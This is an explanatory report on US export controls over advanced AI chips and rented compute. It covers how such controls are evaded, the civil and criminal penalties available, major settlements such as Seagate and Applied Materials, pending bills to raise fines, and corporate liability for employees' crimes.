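# Sanctions for Evading AI Compute Restrictions: Corporate and Individual Liability

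## What compute restrictions forbid and how they are evaded

Compute restrictions are legal limits on who may buy, receive, rent or use the advanced chips that train and run AI systems, or on how much computing power ("compute") someone may use. The most important ones in force are American export controls. They mainly target China, but they also bind firms outside the United States, because American law applies to many advanced chips wherever they are. A company that breaks the rules risks fines, exclusion from American technology and criminal prosecution, and the people who work for it can go to prison.

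### Why governments restrict chips

Chips are the part of AI that a government can most easily control. Anyone can copy software or a published method at almost no cost, but a leading model needs thousands of specialised processors that few companies can design and fewer can manufacture. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, the US government began tightening its semiconductor controls in 2018 with the stated aims of keeping China from the technology for making advanced chips and curtailing its access to the computing and AI applications that such chips support. The second aim matters more here because a firm can get the computing without owning a chip.

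BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised the first broad chip controls of October 2022, states that the controls aim to limit China's ability to modernise its armed forces. The agency's newest rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), lists more dangers, including weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and "weaponized disinformation".

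### The rules and the agencies

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The EAR govern exports from the United States and "reexports" from one foreign country to another. They also govern "in-country transfers", in which goods change user or use without leaving a foreign country, so a sale between two companies in Singapore can break US law.

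A seller needs a licence to send advanced AI chips, or computers built around them, to Macau or to any country in "Country Group D:5", the group of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. Since November 2023, the seller has also needed a licence, wherever the goods are going, if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its head office in one of those places, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). Sales to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary therefore need a licence.

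A licence requirement is not always a ban. In January 2026, BIS moved certain chips, including Nvidia's H200, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China if the applicant meets set conditions (BIS 2026).

The Entity List names organisations to which nobody may send controlled goods without a licence. According to a December 2024 BIS rule, a committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and where appropriate the Treasury, adds names by majority vote and removes them only by unanimous vote. In October 2023 the committee added two Chinese developers of advanced chips and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all. Foundries, which make chips to other firms' designs, then needed a licence to supply them, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

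Ownership has been a weak point of the list. In September 2025, BIS issued a rule extending the list's limits to any company at least half owned by listed entities, but that November it suspended the rule until 9 November 2026 (BIS, 2025).

The Commerce Department, through BIS, shares enforcement with the Justice Department. BIS has its own investigators and can impose fines and issue denial orders, which bar a person or company from taking part in exports subject to the EAR. It cannot bring criminal cases, so it refers them to the Justice Department, whose prosecutors decide whether to charge anyone. The two departments often work on the same facts at the same time, and a company may settle with both on the same day.

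### Where in the supply chain a violation can occur

An AI chip passes through several companies before anyone trains a model on it. A company such as Nvidia or AMD designs the chip and pays a foundry to make it. A server maker puts the chips in computers, usually eight or more to a machine. Resellers and distributors sell the machines on, a data-centre operator installs them, and a cloud customer rents time on them over the internet.

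A chip designer can break the rules by selling to a buyer it has reason to think is a front. A foundry can do so by making restricted chips for a customer that has hidden its real owner, so BIS requires foundries to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless certain evidence shows otherwise. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the November 2026 rule narrows the evidence that counts. A server maker or reseller can ship to one address knowing that the machines will move on to another. An operator can change what its chips are used for after they arrive, and a customer can lie about who it is.

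These firms differ greatly in what they can find out. The designer is far from the final user and may know only the names of its direct customers. A reseller meets the buyer but loses track of the goods after delivery. The data-centre operator has the customer's contract and payment records and can usually see roughly how much computing the customer uses. A rule that covers only the first sale therefore misses much of what happens later, most clearly when computing is rented.

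### Evasion, avoidance and the rented chip

Evasion means breaking a restriction while concealing it. Avoidance means using a gap in the restriction, which is lawful. A firm that breaks a rule openly, because it misread the law or never checked, commits a violation but not evasion. The EAR make it a separate offence to act with intent to evade them, so a person can be punished for the scheme as well as for acting without a required licence.

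For most of the period since 2022, renting compute was a lawful way to avoid the restrictions. BIS had advised in January 2009 that supplying computing capacity over a grid or cloud is not subject to the EAR, and it repeated this in 2014. A Chinese company that could not import a restricted chip could therefore rent the same chip in another country. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that US export controls did not bar data centres from offering remote access to places where shipping the hardware would have needed a licence. Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* reports that the House of Representatives passed a Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, evidently in response to this gap.

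BIS acted first, with an interim final rule, which an agency can bring into force before taking public comments. It filed the text on 16 November 2026, and the rule took effect on publication three days later. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers the chips needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that the chips will go to a data centre providing a significant volume of compute to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country. The requirement applies wherever the data centre is, but the rule does not forbid renting as such.

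"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance, or TPP. The TPP of a single chip is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

where MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second, and the bit length is the size of the numbers it is working on. The 2 is there because each step contains two operations. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of roughly 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. With the weakest chips that the 2023 rule controls on processing performance alone, those with a TPP of 4,800 according to Fenwick's *BIS Publishes New FAQs Related to Updated Advanced Computing Supercomputing Rules*, it would take 2,500. Leading developers train on tens of thousands of chips or more.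 The threshold thus leaves small customers alone and sits far below the scale of a frontier training run.

Capacity at "linked" data centres, those networked to share work as a unified whole, counts together, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by spreading a customer's work over several buildings. If an operator later uses chips that arrived for a legitimate purpose to supply a covered company above the threshold, Morrison Foerster note, that change of use needs a licence, even if the operator had no part in the original export. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that shops and social networks use to choose what to show their users.

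Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability as well as certainty, and the new control applies to what a party knew at the time of the transaction. If a supplier had no sign of a Chinese customer when it shipped, it does not break this provision when one appears a year later, but the operator that takes on the customer may. To make it harder to plead ignorance, BIS also requires data centres, foundries and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on who owns and controls their customers.

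Press accounts differ on who has time to comply. The 90-day period applies to data centres that were already serving covered companies above the threshold before publication, not to new arrangements. Those data centres must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November 2026, or "face future export restrictions". A separate 30-day clause protects certain shipments that were already in transit. The comment period closes on 19 January 2027.

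Suppose an operator in Japan rents 1,000 H200s, about 15.8 million TPP, to a company based in Shanghai. On Wiley's reading, this was lawful in October 2026. Today the operator needs a licence, although it has until February if the service was already running. If it cuts the rental to 600 chips at a single site with no links to other sites, the total falls to about 9.5 million TPP, which is under the threshold, and this is again avoidance. If it keeps all 1,000 running and records the customer as a Japanese firm that it knows to be a shell, it is evading the rule.

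Officials' language tends to blur this line. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), John Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, called the old position a loophole that China had exploited "for years", while BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to stop firms from circumventing "existing restrictions". These descriptions conflict, because there was no loophole if the restrictions already covered renting. Morrison Foerster also call the rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments "contestable". Punishing those deployments now would be hard to justify. A firm that relied on the agency's published advice has about the strongest possible defence to a charge of wilful wrongdoing, and penalising conduct that looked lawful at the time does not deter evasion.

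The law is less clear on purchases by Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration. That rule had moved some older licence requirements to a different part of the EAR, and compliance staff began to ask whether these had lapsed too. Meanwhile, subsidiaries in Singapore, Malaysia and elsewhere bought advanced chips. On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance that the parent-company test had applied without interruption since November 2023, though Tech Times reports that some officials privately disagreed. If BIS is right, the sellers broke the law, but the case for a heavy penalty is much weaker against those that dealt openly with a known Chinese subsidiary than against those that disguised the buyer.

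### How evaders conceal a sale

A licensing system depends on people accurately reporting what the goods are, where they are going, who will use them and for what. Evasion usually involves giving false information about one of these.

In a front-company scheme, a newly formed firm with no visible tie to China or to a listed entity places the order, and the documents omit the real customer. Buyers can also evade the restrictions without a new company by lying about the end user or end use. For example, a genuine business may sign a declaration that the servers are for its own use when it has already agreed to pass them on. Such misstatements are themselves violations of the EAR.

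Diversion hides the real destination of goods by sending them, lawfully or apparently so, to a country with lighter controls and then moving them on. To counter this, the November 2026 rule requires a licence for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. Companies with a US head office or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting duties. This exemption may prove to be a weakness. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) relays a CBS News finding that some Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia. Whether any given deal was unlawful depends on who the final user was and who knew it. The ownership test should catch a US subsidiary of a Chinese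 group, but only if someone traces the ownership.

Evaders often combine these methods, all of which leave someone in the supply chain relying in good faith on false documents. If a reseller lies, for example, the server maker can violate the restrictions without knowing it.

### Civil and criminal liability

The law's treatment of the unwitting server maker depends on the kind of liability. Civil liability under the EAR is strict for most violations, so BIS need only show that the violation more likely than not occurred, not that the company knew or intended anything. BIS can then impose a fine, a denial order or both. Some rules, however, including the remote-access control, require knowledge for a violation. A company that ships chips to Malaysia without a required licence is liable even if it made an honest mistake. If it ships them to a data centre in Japan, it is liable under the remote-access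 control only if it knew, in the EAR's broad sense, about the covered customer.

To establish criminal liability, the Justice Department must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant acted wilfully, that is, knowing the conduct was unlawful. A conviction can bring fines for a company and years in prison for an individual, and it carries a public condemnation that a civil settlement does not. One scheme can lead to both a prosecution of the manager who forged the papers and a civil penalty for the employer that shipped the goods.

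### The company as a legal person

A company is a legal person, so it can own property, sign contracts, hold an export licence, pay a fine and stand trial. Its shareholders do not normally owe its debts or penalties, and a subsidiary is a separate legal person from its parent. A front company is useful for evasion because it can take the blame and has little to lose. The parent-company test in the EAR disregards the separation between parent and subsidiary when determining who needs a licence, but it does not by itself make the parent liable for the subsidiary's penalties.

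A company acts only through people. Those who sign a false declaration or approve the shipment can be personally liable alongside the company, even if the employer received the money. Because a company has no mind of its own, the law must use what lawyers call attribution, which treats an employee's knowledge that a customer is a front as the company's knowledge.

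## The penalties the law allows and what companies have paid

ECRA sets upper limits on fines and prison terms, and BIS or a court chooses the penalty within those limits. For a large sale of AI servers, the civil fine alone can reach twice the sale price. The largest fine BIS has imposed on its own, against the disk-drive maker Seagate, was about a quarter of the price of the goods sold.

### What the statute allows

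ECRA's *Penalties* section in the U.S. Code sets separate criminal and civil sanctions. Anyone who wilfully breaks the export rules, or wilfully attempts, conspires or helps to do so, faces a criminal fine of up to $1 million. An individual also faces up to 20 years in prison. Both limits apply to each violation, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties* page, so an individual convicted on ten counts faces a nominal maximum of $10 million and 200 years, though judges sentence far below such totals.

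The civil maximum is often much larger. For each violation, BIS can impose the greater of a fixed sum and twice the value of the transaction. Congress set the fixed sum at $300,000 in 2018, and yearly inflation adjustments had raised it to $374,474 by January 2025. The online federal code still listed that figure in August 2026 (eCFR, *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties*). It did not rise in 2026 because the government shutdown of autumn 2025 stopped the Bureau of Labor Statistics from producing the October price data used in the adjustment formula. Vought (2026), in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, instructed agencies to keep the 2025 amounts because the law does not authorize them to use another month's data.

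Twice the value of a sale is the higher of the two limits when the sale exceeds $187,237. A single server with eight advanced chips generally costs more than that, so in AI hardware cases the fixed sum matters mainly for violations with little or no price attached, such as a failure to keep records. BIS can also revoke the offender's licences, in addition to imposing fines and denial orders.

A criminal conviction under ECRA also brings mandatory forfeiture, the loss of property connected with the crime. Forfeiture covers property used in the violation, the exported goods and the "gross proceeds" of the sale. Gross proceeds are the whole price, not just the profit, so a dealer who resells servers at a thin margin can lose far more to forfeiture than to a $1 million fine. The civil provisions contain no equivalent, so a civil fine has to both remove the profit and punish the violator.

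Under section 3571(d) of Title 18 of the US Code, which applies to most federal crimes, a court may fine a defendant up to twice the gross gain from the offence, or twice the gross loss it caused to others, if that exceeds the limit in the specific statute. The court can decline to use this rule if calculating the gain would unduly complicate or prolong sentencing. The Supreme Court held in *Southern Union v. United States* (2012) that a jury must find, beyond reasonable doubt, any fact that raises a corporate defendant's maximum fine. Prosecutors who want the larger fine must therefore prove the gain at trial or get the company to admit it in a plea agreement. The loss measure is of little help in export cases, because the harm is to national security and nobody in particular has lost money.

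Companies and individuals can both face fines, forfeiture, licence revocation and export bans, and ECRA sets the same limits for both. Only individuals can be imprisoned. A freelance broker who arranges a large sale therefore faces the same maximum civil penalty as the multinational that made the servers, although the broker could never pay it. After a conviction, BIS can deny the offender export privileges for up to ten years, and can extend the ban to anyone connected to them through ownership, control or a position of responsibility. Someone who has not been charged can therefore lose the right to export, though BIS must first show the connection and offer a hearing.

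### A $300 million sale of servers

Suppose a US company sells $300 million of restricted servers to a distributor in Malaysia without the required licence. The maximum civil penalty is $600 million, even if the sale was an honest mistake.

If the company acted wilfully, the Justice Department could prosecute too. The fine under ECRA would be at most $1 million per count, or a third of one per cent of the price, but forfeiture would take the $300 million in proceeds. The general rule on fines allows up to twice the "gross gain". The statute does not define that term, so prosecutors and defence lawyers would argue about its meaning. The maximum fine would be $600 million if the gain is everything the company received, but $100 million if the servers cost $250 million to build and the gain is only the $50 million left over.

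The manager who arranged the sale would face the same limits on fines and up to 20 years in prison for each count.

The $600 million civil maximum applies to one violation, and a single shipment can produce several. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance on Charging and Penalty Determinations in Settlement of Administrative Enforcement Cases* gives the example of an exporter that misclassifies an item, ships it without a licence and files an electronic export declaration with two false statements, which makes three violations. On a literal reading of ECRA, each violation has its own maximum of twice the transaction value, so three violations on a $300 million shipment would come to $1.8 billion. In settlements, BIS generally charges only the most serious violation per transaction. If the company refuses to settle and the case goes before an administrative law judge, BIS reserves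 the right to bring every available charge, which probably gives companies a strong reason to settle.

### How BIS arrives at a figure

The same guidance explains how BIS's Office of Export Enforcement sets penalties in settlements, which end many of its cases. The office first decides whether to seek a monetary penalty. It can instead close the case, or send a warning letter if the violation was minor. For slightly more serious cases, it can impose a suspended denial order, which takes effect only if the company fails to carry out the training or other compliance measures BIS demands.

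If the office seeks a fine, its director decides whether the case is "egregious", meaning a particularly serious violation that calls for a strong response. The director gives the most weight to three considerations. The first is whether the company acted wilfully or recklessly, which includes hiding the conduct or ignoring warning signs. The second is how much the company's managers knew or had reason to know. The third is the harm to the purposes of the controls, which depends on how sensitive the item was, who received it and whether BIS would likely have granted a licence. Sending advanced AI chips to a military laboratory would count as serious harm even if the sender had only been careless.

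The office then asks whether the company made a voluntary self-disclosure. The two answers determine the "base penalty". For the $300 million sale, the possible base penalties are as follows.

| | Not egregious | Egregious |
|---|---|---|
| Company disclosed the violation | Up to half the transaction value: $150 million | Up to half the statutory maximum: $300 million |
| Company did not disclose it | Up to the transaction value: $300 million | Up to the statutory maximum: $600 million |

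Disclosure halves the upper limit in both columns. A company that uncovers a deliberate scheme and reports it has the same limit as one that made an ordinary mistake and waited for BIS to find it. The table's four figures are upper limits, and BIS can pick any base below them, so a company cannot calculate its penalty in advance with much confidence.

The office raises the base penalty for management involvement, a pattern of violations, concealment, or a deliberate decision not to report a significant violation. It lowers the penalty for prompt correction, exceptional cooperation, or evidence that BIS would probably have granted a licence. Other factors, including the company's size and experience, its record, and the quality of its compliance programme at the time of the violation, can raise or lower the penalty. The penalty cannot exceed the statutory maximum, so when the base penalty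 in an egregious case is already the maximum, only mitigating factors can change it.

BIS may also suspend or defer payment if a company has limited ability to pay, and may collect the whole amount if the company later breaks the settlement. If the company is also paying substantial criminal penalties, BIS may accept a smaller civil one. BIS warns in its guidance that such combined settlements are of limited use as precedents.

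BIS adopted this method in September 2024. Before then, it had capped penalties far below the statutory limits in cases that were not egregious. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Administrative and Enforcement Provisions* (2024), the rule that removed the caps, gives the example of a $100 million transaction that the company had disclosed, for which the base penalty could not exceed $125,000. The limit for the same transaction is now $50 million. The rule also abolished fixed percentage discounts, including one of up to 25 per cent for a first offence, because companies had come to treat them as entitlements. BIS made these changes without Congress, and they gave it far more discretion in ordinary cases.

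The guidance's definition of transaction value could make a large difference to penalties for rented compute. Transaction value normally means the invoice price, but where the exporter leases US-origin goods, BIS will generally use the value of the lease. Suppose an operator gives a covered Chinese company remote access to $35 million worth of chips for three months, for $5 million, without the licence that the November 2026 rule requires. If BIS treats the contract as a lease, the maximum civil penalty is $10 million. If it uses the value of the hardware, the maximum is $70 million. The guidance predates the rule and does not mention remote access, so either reading is possible. Under the lease reading, renting out chips illegally would carry a lower maximum penalty than selling them illegally, even though the customer gets the use of the same chips.

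### Seagate and Applied Materials

The two largest stand-alone BIS penalties were both for sales to a well-known Chinese company on the Entity List. Neither seller needed a front company or a false destination.

In August 2020, BIS extended its controls on Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, to many foreign-made goods produced with American technology or equipment. Seagate's two competitors in hard disk drives stopped supplying Huawei, but Seagate concluded that the rule did not cover its drives and kept shipping them. According to BIS's order of April 2023, Seagate shipped more than 7.4 million drives, worth about $1.1 billion, over the following 13 months. Seagate agreed to pay $300 million in quarterly instalments of $15 million over five years. At 5 per cent annual interest, the payments were worth about $264 million at the start of the five years. BIS also imposed a denial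 order, which it suspended on condition that Seagate kept to the settlement.

The statutory maximum in Seagate's case was about $2.2 billion, and the company paid less than a seventh of it. Commerce Department officials said at the time that the fine was more than twice Seagate's net profit on the sales. Both can be true because the profit on a disk drive is a small part of its price, so a fine that looks lenient relative to the price can still leave the seller worse off than if it had obeyed the law.

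Applied Materials, a California company that makes chip-manufacturing equipment, also relied on its own reading of the rules. Kharon (2026), a research firm that covers sanctions and export controls, describes how the violation came about. In September 2020, BIS told Applied by letter that certain sales to SMIC, China's leading foundry, now needed a licence, and three months later it put SMIC on the Entity List. Applied feared that waiting for a licence could put $1 billion a year of business at risk. It began partly assembling its ion implanters in the United States and shipping them to its South Korean subsidiary for completion. These machines fire charged atoms into silicon to change its electrical properties. Applied reasoned that a machine "substantially transformed" in South Korea was no longer American. That test exists in customs law, where it helps to determine tariffs, but not in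 the EAR.

Applied and its subsidiary settled with BIS in February 2026 for $252 million. Peters (2026), the head of export enforcement at BIS, called this "a statutory maximum penalty" in testimony to a House subcommittee. If the maximum was twice the transaction value, the machines were worth about $126 million. Under the guidance, BIS can set the base penalty at the statutory maximum only in an egregious case that the company did not disclose, so it seems to have taken a severe view of what it also described as a legal mistake. In an interview with Kharon, the export-controls lawyer Fisher-Owens took the figure as a sign that BIS will pursue high penalties where it sees "no real mitigation". He added that the agency chose to mention Applied's multibillion-dollar revenue in the settlement papers.

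At Applied's ratio, Seagate would have owed $2.2 billion. Differences in the facts explain at most part of the gap, since both companies made large sales to a listed customer based on a mistaken reading of the law. BIS's policy had changed between the two cases. *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (Carlson, 2025) had already described a steep rise in export-control penalties, which once looked trivial compared with those for foreign bribery. A company that used Seagate's settlement in 2023 to estimate its own exposure would have underestimated it by a factor of about seven.

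### The settlements side by side

The table compares these two cases with two that involved criminal charges against the company. Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design software, pleaded guilty in 2025 over sales to a Chinese military university and also paid BIS a civil penalty. ZTE, a Chinese telecoms manufacturer, pleaded guilty in 2017 over shipments to Iran. BIS and the Justice Department announced the transaction values for Seagate, Cadence and ZTE, while the value for Applied is derived from the size of its fine.

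| Company and year | Transaction value | Penalty | Penalty divided by value | Individuals charged in the same resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate, 2023 | About $1.1 billion | $300 million, civil | 0.27 | None |
| Applied Materials, 2026 | About $126 million | $252 million, civil | 2.0 | None |
| Cadence, 2025 | About $45 million | About $140 million, criminal and civil | 3.1 | None |
| ZTE, 2017 | About $32 million | $1.19 billion, criminal and civil, with $300 million suspended | 37 | None |

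The ratios reflect more than severity. ZTE's is so high partly because the $32 million counts only American goods sent to Iran, while the penalty also covered shipments to North Korea and lies to investigators. Cadence's exceeds two because it combines penalties from two departments. Even so, the companies in the criminal cases paid far more relative to their sales than Seagate did. The difference comes from forfeiture, larger fines under other provisions and the number of violations charged, since ECRA's $1 million fine cannot account for it.

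Most BIS settlements are much smaller. In the first months of 2026 the agency fined the German engineering company Exyte $1.5 million, and settled with the health-care company Solventum and with Coastal PVA Technology for slightly more each. Coastal had sold SMIC brushes for cleaning silicon wafers. The brushes needed a licence only because SMIC was on the Entity List, and a senior executive told BIS that the company had not known this. Exyte's Chinese subsidiary had not realised that American law could apply to a sale between two companies in China. These fines are meant to make other small exporters learn the rules. They will learn more slowly without training, and CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) finds that government training and outreach have slowed while penalties have risen.

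Few of these cases involve evasion in the strict sense. Applied and Seagate dealt openly with their customers, and Coastal did not know it was breaking a rule. The settlements are therefore a better guide to what companies pay for a mistaken or careless sale than for a smuggling scheme. The AI chip smuggling cases in Texas and Florida that Peters mentioned to the subcommittee are criminal.

### TSMC and Huawei

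In one unfinished matter, the Taiwanese foundry TSMC made chips for the Chinese design company Sophgo, and one of them was found in an AI processor sold by Huawei. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. The maximum penalty is twice the transaction value, so a $1 billion fine would imply sales of at least $500 million.

TSMC has said that it stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020. If Sophgo deceived TSMC, strict liability would be harsh, because a company can owe hundreds of millions of dollars for believing a customer. The guidance softens this somewhat. If TSMC was neither reckless nor aware of the violation, BIS could hardly call the case egregious except on the ground of harm, and the base penalty in a non-egregious case is at most the transaction value. To justify a figure near the maximum, BIS would have to show that TSMC missed warning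 signs, such as a design that closely resembled Huawei's.

The Huawei prosecution shows how slowly a criminal case can move against a company with the money to fight it. Federal prosecutors in Brooklyn announced an indictment in January 2019 that accused Huawei of misleading banks about its business in Iran, and a year later they added charges of racketeering and theft of trade secrets. They also charged Huawei's chief financial officer, Meng Wanzhou, whom Canada arrested at the request of the United States. Meng reached an agreement with prosecutors in September 2021 and went home, and the court dismissed the charges against her the next year, but the case against the company continued. In July 2025, more than six years after the indictment, Judge Ann Donnelly denied Huawei's motion to dismiss most of the charges.

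The charges in that case are for sanctions violations, bank fraud and racketeering, not ECRA violations, so ECRA's maximum penalties would not govern the sentence. Prosecutors often charge export cases this way because the other statutes carry heavier fines or allow more time to bring charges, and because a lie to a bank is easier to explain to a jury than a licensing rule.

### Whether the fines are too low

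Peters told the subcommittee that ECRA's financial penalties are "not enough to punish and deter bad actors" or to create a culture of compliance in companies. Violators know that BIS has few investigators, he said, so they divert more goods through more complicated networks. If the agency cannot catch a larger share of them, he argued, it needs to impose heavier penalties on those it does catch.

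He supported this by comparing ECRA's civil penalty limits with those of the Arms Export Control Act, which governs weapons and other military goods. He said the maximum under that act is about $1.2 million per unlawful transaction.

Since an amendment of December 2022, arms-export law has also allowed a penalty of twice the transaction value for ordinary violations, so on large sales it has the same ceiling as ECRA. Peters's comparison uses only a flat $1.2 million for arms-export law, which works against his argument for any large sale, because ECRA allows $600 million on $300 million of servers. Arms-export maximums also vary by category. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Export Controls and Sanctions Regulatory Agencies Increase Civil Monetary Penalties* (2025) lists one category, for prohibited payments, with a maximum of $1,055,721 or five times the payment, and another with a flat maximum of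 $1,256,607, which can be far below twice the value of a large sale.

The comparison does hold for small transactions. On a $50,000 sale, the maximum penalty is $374,474 under ECRA and about $1.2 million under arms-export law. The difference disappears once the sale reaches about $600,000, the price of perhaps two advanced AI servers. The difference matters for spare parts, software with a low licence fee and false statements that involve no sale. Even in these cases, ECRA penalties can be large, because the fixed sum applies to each violation. A company that sells $2 million of goods in 100 parcels of $20,000 each could be fined up to about $37 million.

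The Applied settlement gives Peters better support. Applied paid what BIS called the maximum, which was about a quarter of the $1 billion a year it had feared losing. That $1 billion was revenue, not profit, and Applied did not set out to break the law, but a company that deliberately made the same calculation could have found the fine bearable. Seagate's case weakens the argument for a higher maximum, because BIS could have fined Seagate about $1.9 billion more under existing law. Raising the maximum has no effect if BIS sets fines well below the current one.

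Peters also argued that enforcement pays for itself. In fiscal year 2025, on a budget of $87 million, his office generated $278 million, made up of $192 million in criminal and administrative penalties, $81 million in forfeitures and $5 million in restitution. This supports hiring investigators more than raising fines. The total also depends heavily on single cases. The civil penalty against Cadence was $95 million, about half of the year's penalties if BIS counted it in full.

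### The proposal to double the ceiling

A bill in Congress, the ECRA Penalty Increase Act (H.R. 5853), would do what Peters asked. The U.S. House of Representatives' *To amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018* (2025) would raise the fixed sum to $1.2 million and the multiple from two to four times the transaction value. The maximum penalty for the $300 million sale would rise from $600 million to $1.2 billion. Representative Keith Self of Texas, the bill's sponsor, said offenders "should pay a price that actually hurts", according to his office's *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement* (2025). His office gives the current fixed sum as $300,000, but inflation adjustments have already raised it to $374,474, so the bill would slightly more than triple it.

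Doubling the statutory maximum would double the base penalty in egregious cases, because BIS's guidance ties that base to the maximum. In other cases the guidance ties the base to the transaction value, so it would not change. On the $300 million sale, an undisclosed egregious violation would have a base of up to $1.2 billion, while an undisclosed ordinary one would stay at $300 million. A wider gap between the penalties for deliberate and careless offenders is sensible if the aim is to deter evasion. It would also give BIS more leverage in negotiations, because a company would fear a finding of egregiousness far more than it does now.

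The bill would not change the criminal penalties of a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison, and prosecutors would still rely on forfeiture and the general rule on gains. The bill applies only to violations committed after it becomes law, so it would not cover TSMC's past sales or the chips that smugglers have already moved.

The bill has support in both parties but has moved slowly. Self and Representative Michael McCaul introduced it in October 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 44–0 on 22 April 2026, according to wtfvote.us' bill-tracking page, *To amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018*. Senators John Kennedy and Andy Kim proposed the same increases in S. 4883, dated 24 June 2026 (U.S. Senate, *To amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018*). wtfvote.us' *A bill to amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018* records no action on the Senate bill after its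 referral to the Banking Committee.

The quickest way for a small measure like this to become law is as part of the annual defence bill, which is how Congress passed ECRA in 2018. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the 2027 bill on 8 December. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, names three measures in the bill on exports of chips and chipmaking machines, and the penalty increase is not among them. This suggests the increase was left out, but the coverage could have missed it, because the amendment is only a few lines long and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has nine divisions, on subjects as far from chips as forests and water projects.

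The government generally has five years from a violation to bring an export-control case. Another proposal, H.R. 8202, which appears among the related bills in LegiPlex's *US Federal House Bill HB5853*, would give it ten. Congress made the same change for sanctions violations in April 2024. Five years is short for an investigation that has to trace goods through several countries, and BIS partly makes up for this by giving companies credit if they sign a "tolling agreement", which pauses the limitation period while talks continue. In Applied's case, BIS put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020 and settled with the company in February 2026, so by then any violation from the first weeks after the listing was out of time unless Applied had agreed to extend the period. An evader who expects to keep a scheme hidden for five years has no reason to sign such an agreement, so a longer limitation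 period could matter more to that person than a higher fine.

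## When a company answers for what its employees do

Countries differ widely on when a company is criminally liable for an employee's crime. In the United States, one salesperson's crime can be enough to convict a multinational. In England, until recently, prosecutors usually had to show that someone at the very top of the company had committed the offence. The difference matters in the largest AI chip prosecution so far. The Justice Department accuses a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro of smuggling but has not charged the company.

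### The American rule

US federal courts use a rule called respondeat superior, Latin for "let the master answer". It is a form of vicarious liability (liability for someone else's act) and began as a rule about compensation. If a shop's driver ran over a pedestrian while making a delivery, the shop had to pay.

In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), the Supreme Court accepted that a company can be criminally liable for what its employees do. An assistant traffic manager had secretly refunded part of the published freight rate to a sugar company. A federal statute prohibited such refunds and treated an employee's act as the railroad's own. The railroad objected that a fine would punish its innocent shareholders. The Court replied that companies carried out most of the country's business, and that the government could not control their conduct if it could punish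 only individuals. Later courts extended the rule to federal crimes in general.

Under the modern rule, a company is guilty if an employee or other agent commits a crime within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. The employee's rank is irrelevant. "Scope" covers the kind of work the person does for the company, even when they do it illegally, so a sales manager who falsifies a customer's end-use statement is still doing sales work. The law also attributes the employee's state of mind to the company, so one employee who knew that the sale was unlawful is enough for a criminal export-control conviction. A separate dispute concerns collective knowledge, the theory that a company can be guilty even when no single employee knew enough.

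A company can be convicted of a crime its employee committed even if it had told the employee not to do it. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), managers at a hotel in Portland, Oregon, had told their purchasing agent not to join a boycott of suppliers who refused to fund a local tourism association. He threatened a supplier anyway, and later said he had acted out of personal irritation. The appeals court upheld the company's conviction. In *United States v. Ionia Management* (2009), a shipping company whose crew had dumped oily waste at sea argued that prosecutors should have to prove it lacked an effective compliance programme. The appeals court that covers New York rejected that argument. Its decisions bind the Manhattan court hearing the Super Micro case.

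A company is more likely to escape liability if the employee was not trying to benefit it. In *Standard Oil Company of Texas v. United States* (1962), employees falsified records to help an outside oil producer, and the appeals court reversed their employer's conviction because they had been serving someone else. *United States v. Sun-Diamond Growers* (1998) shows how narrow this exception is. An executive at a farming cooperative used its money, without its knowledge, for illegal campaign contributions meant to please the agriculture secretary. The cooperative argued that it was the victim of his fraud, but the court upheld its conviction on those charges because a jury could find that he also hoped to win political favour for the cooperative.

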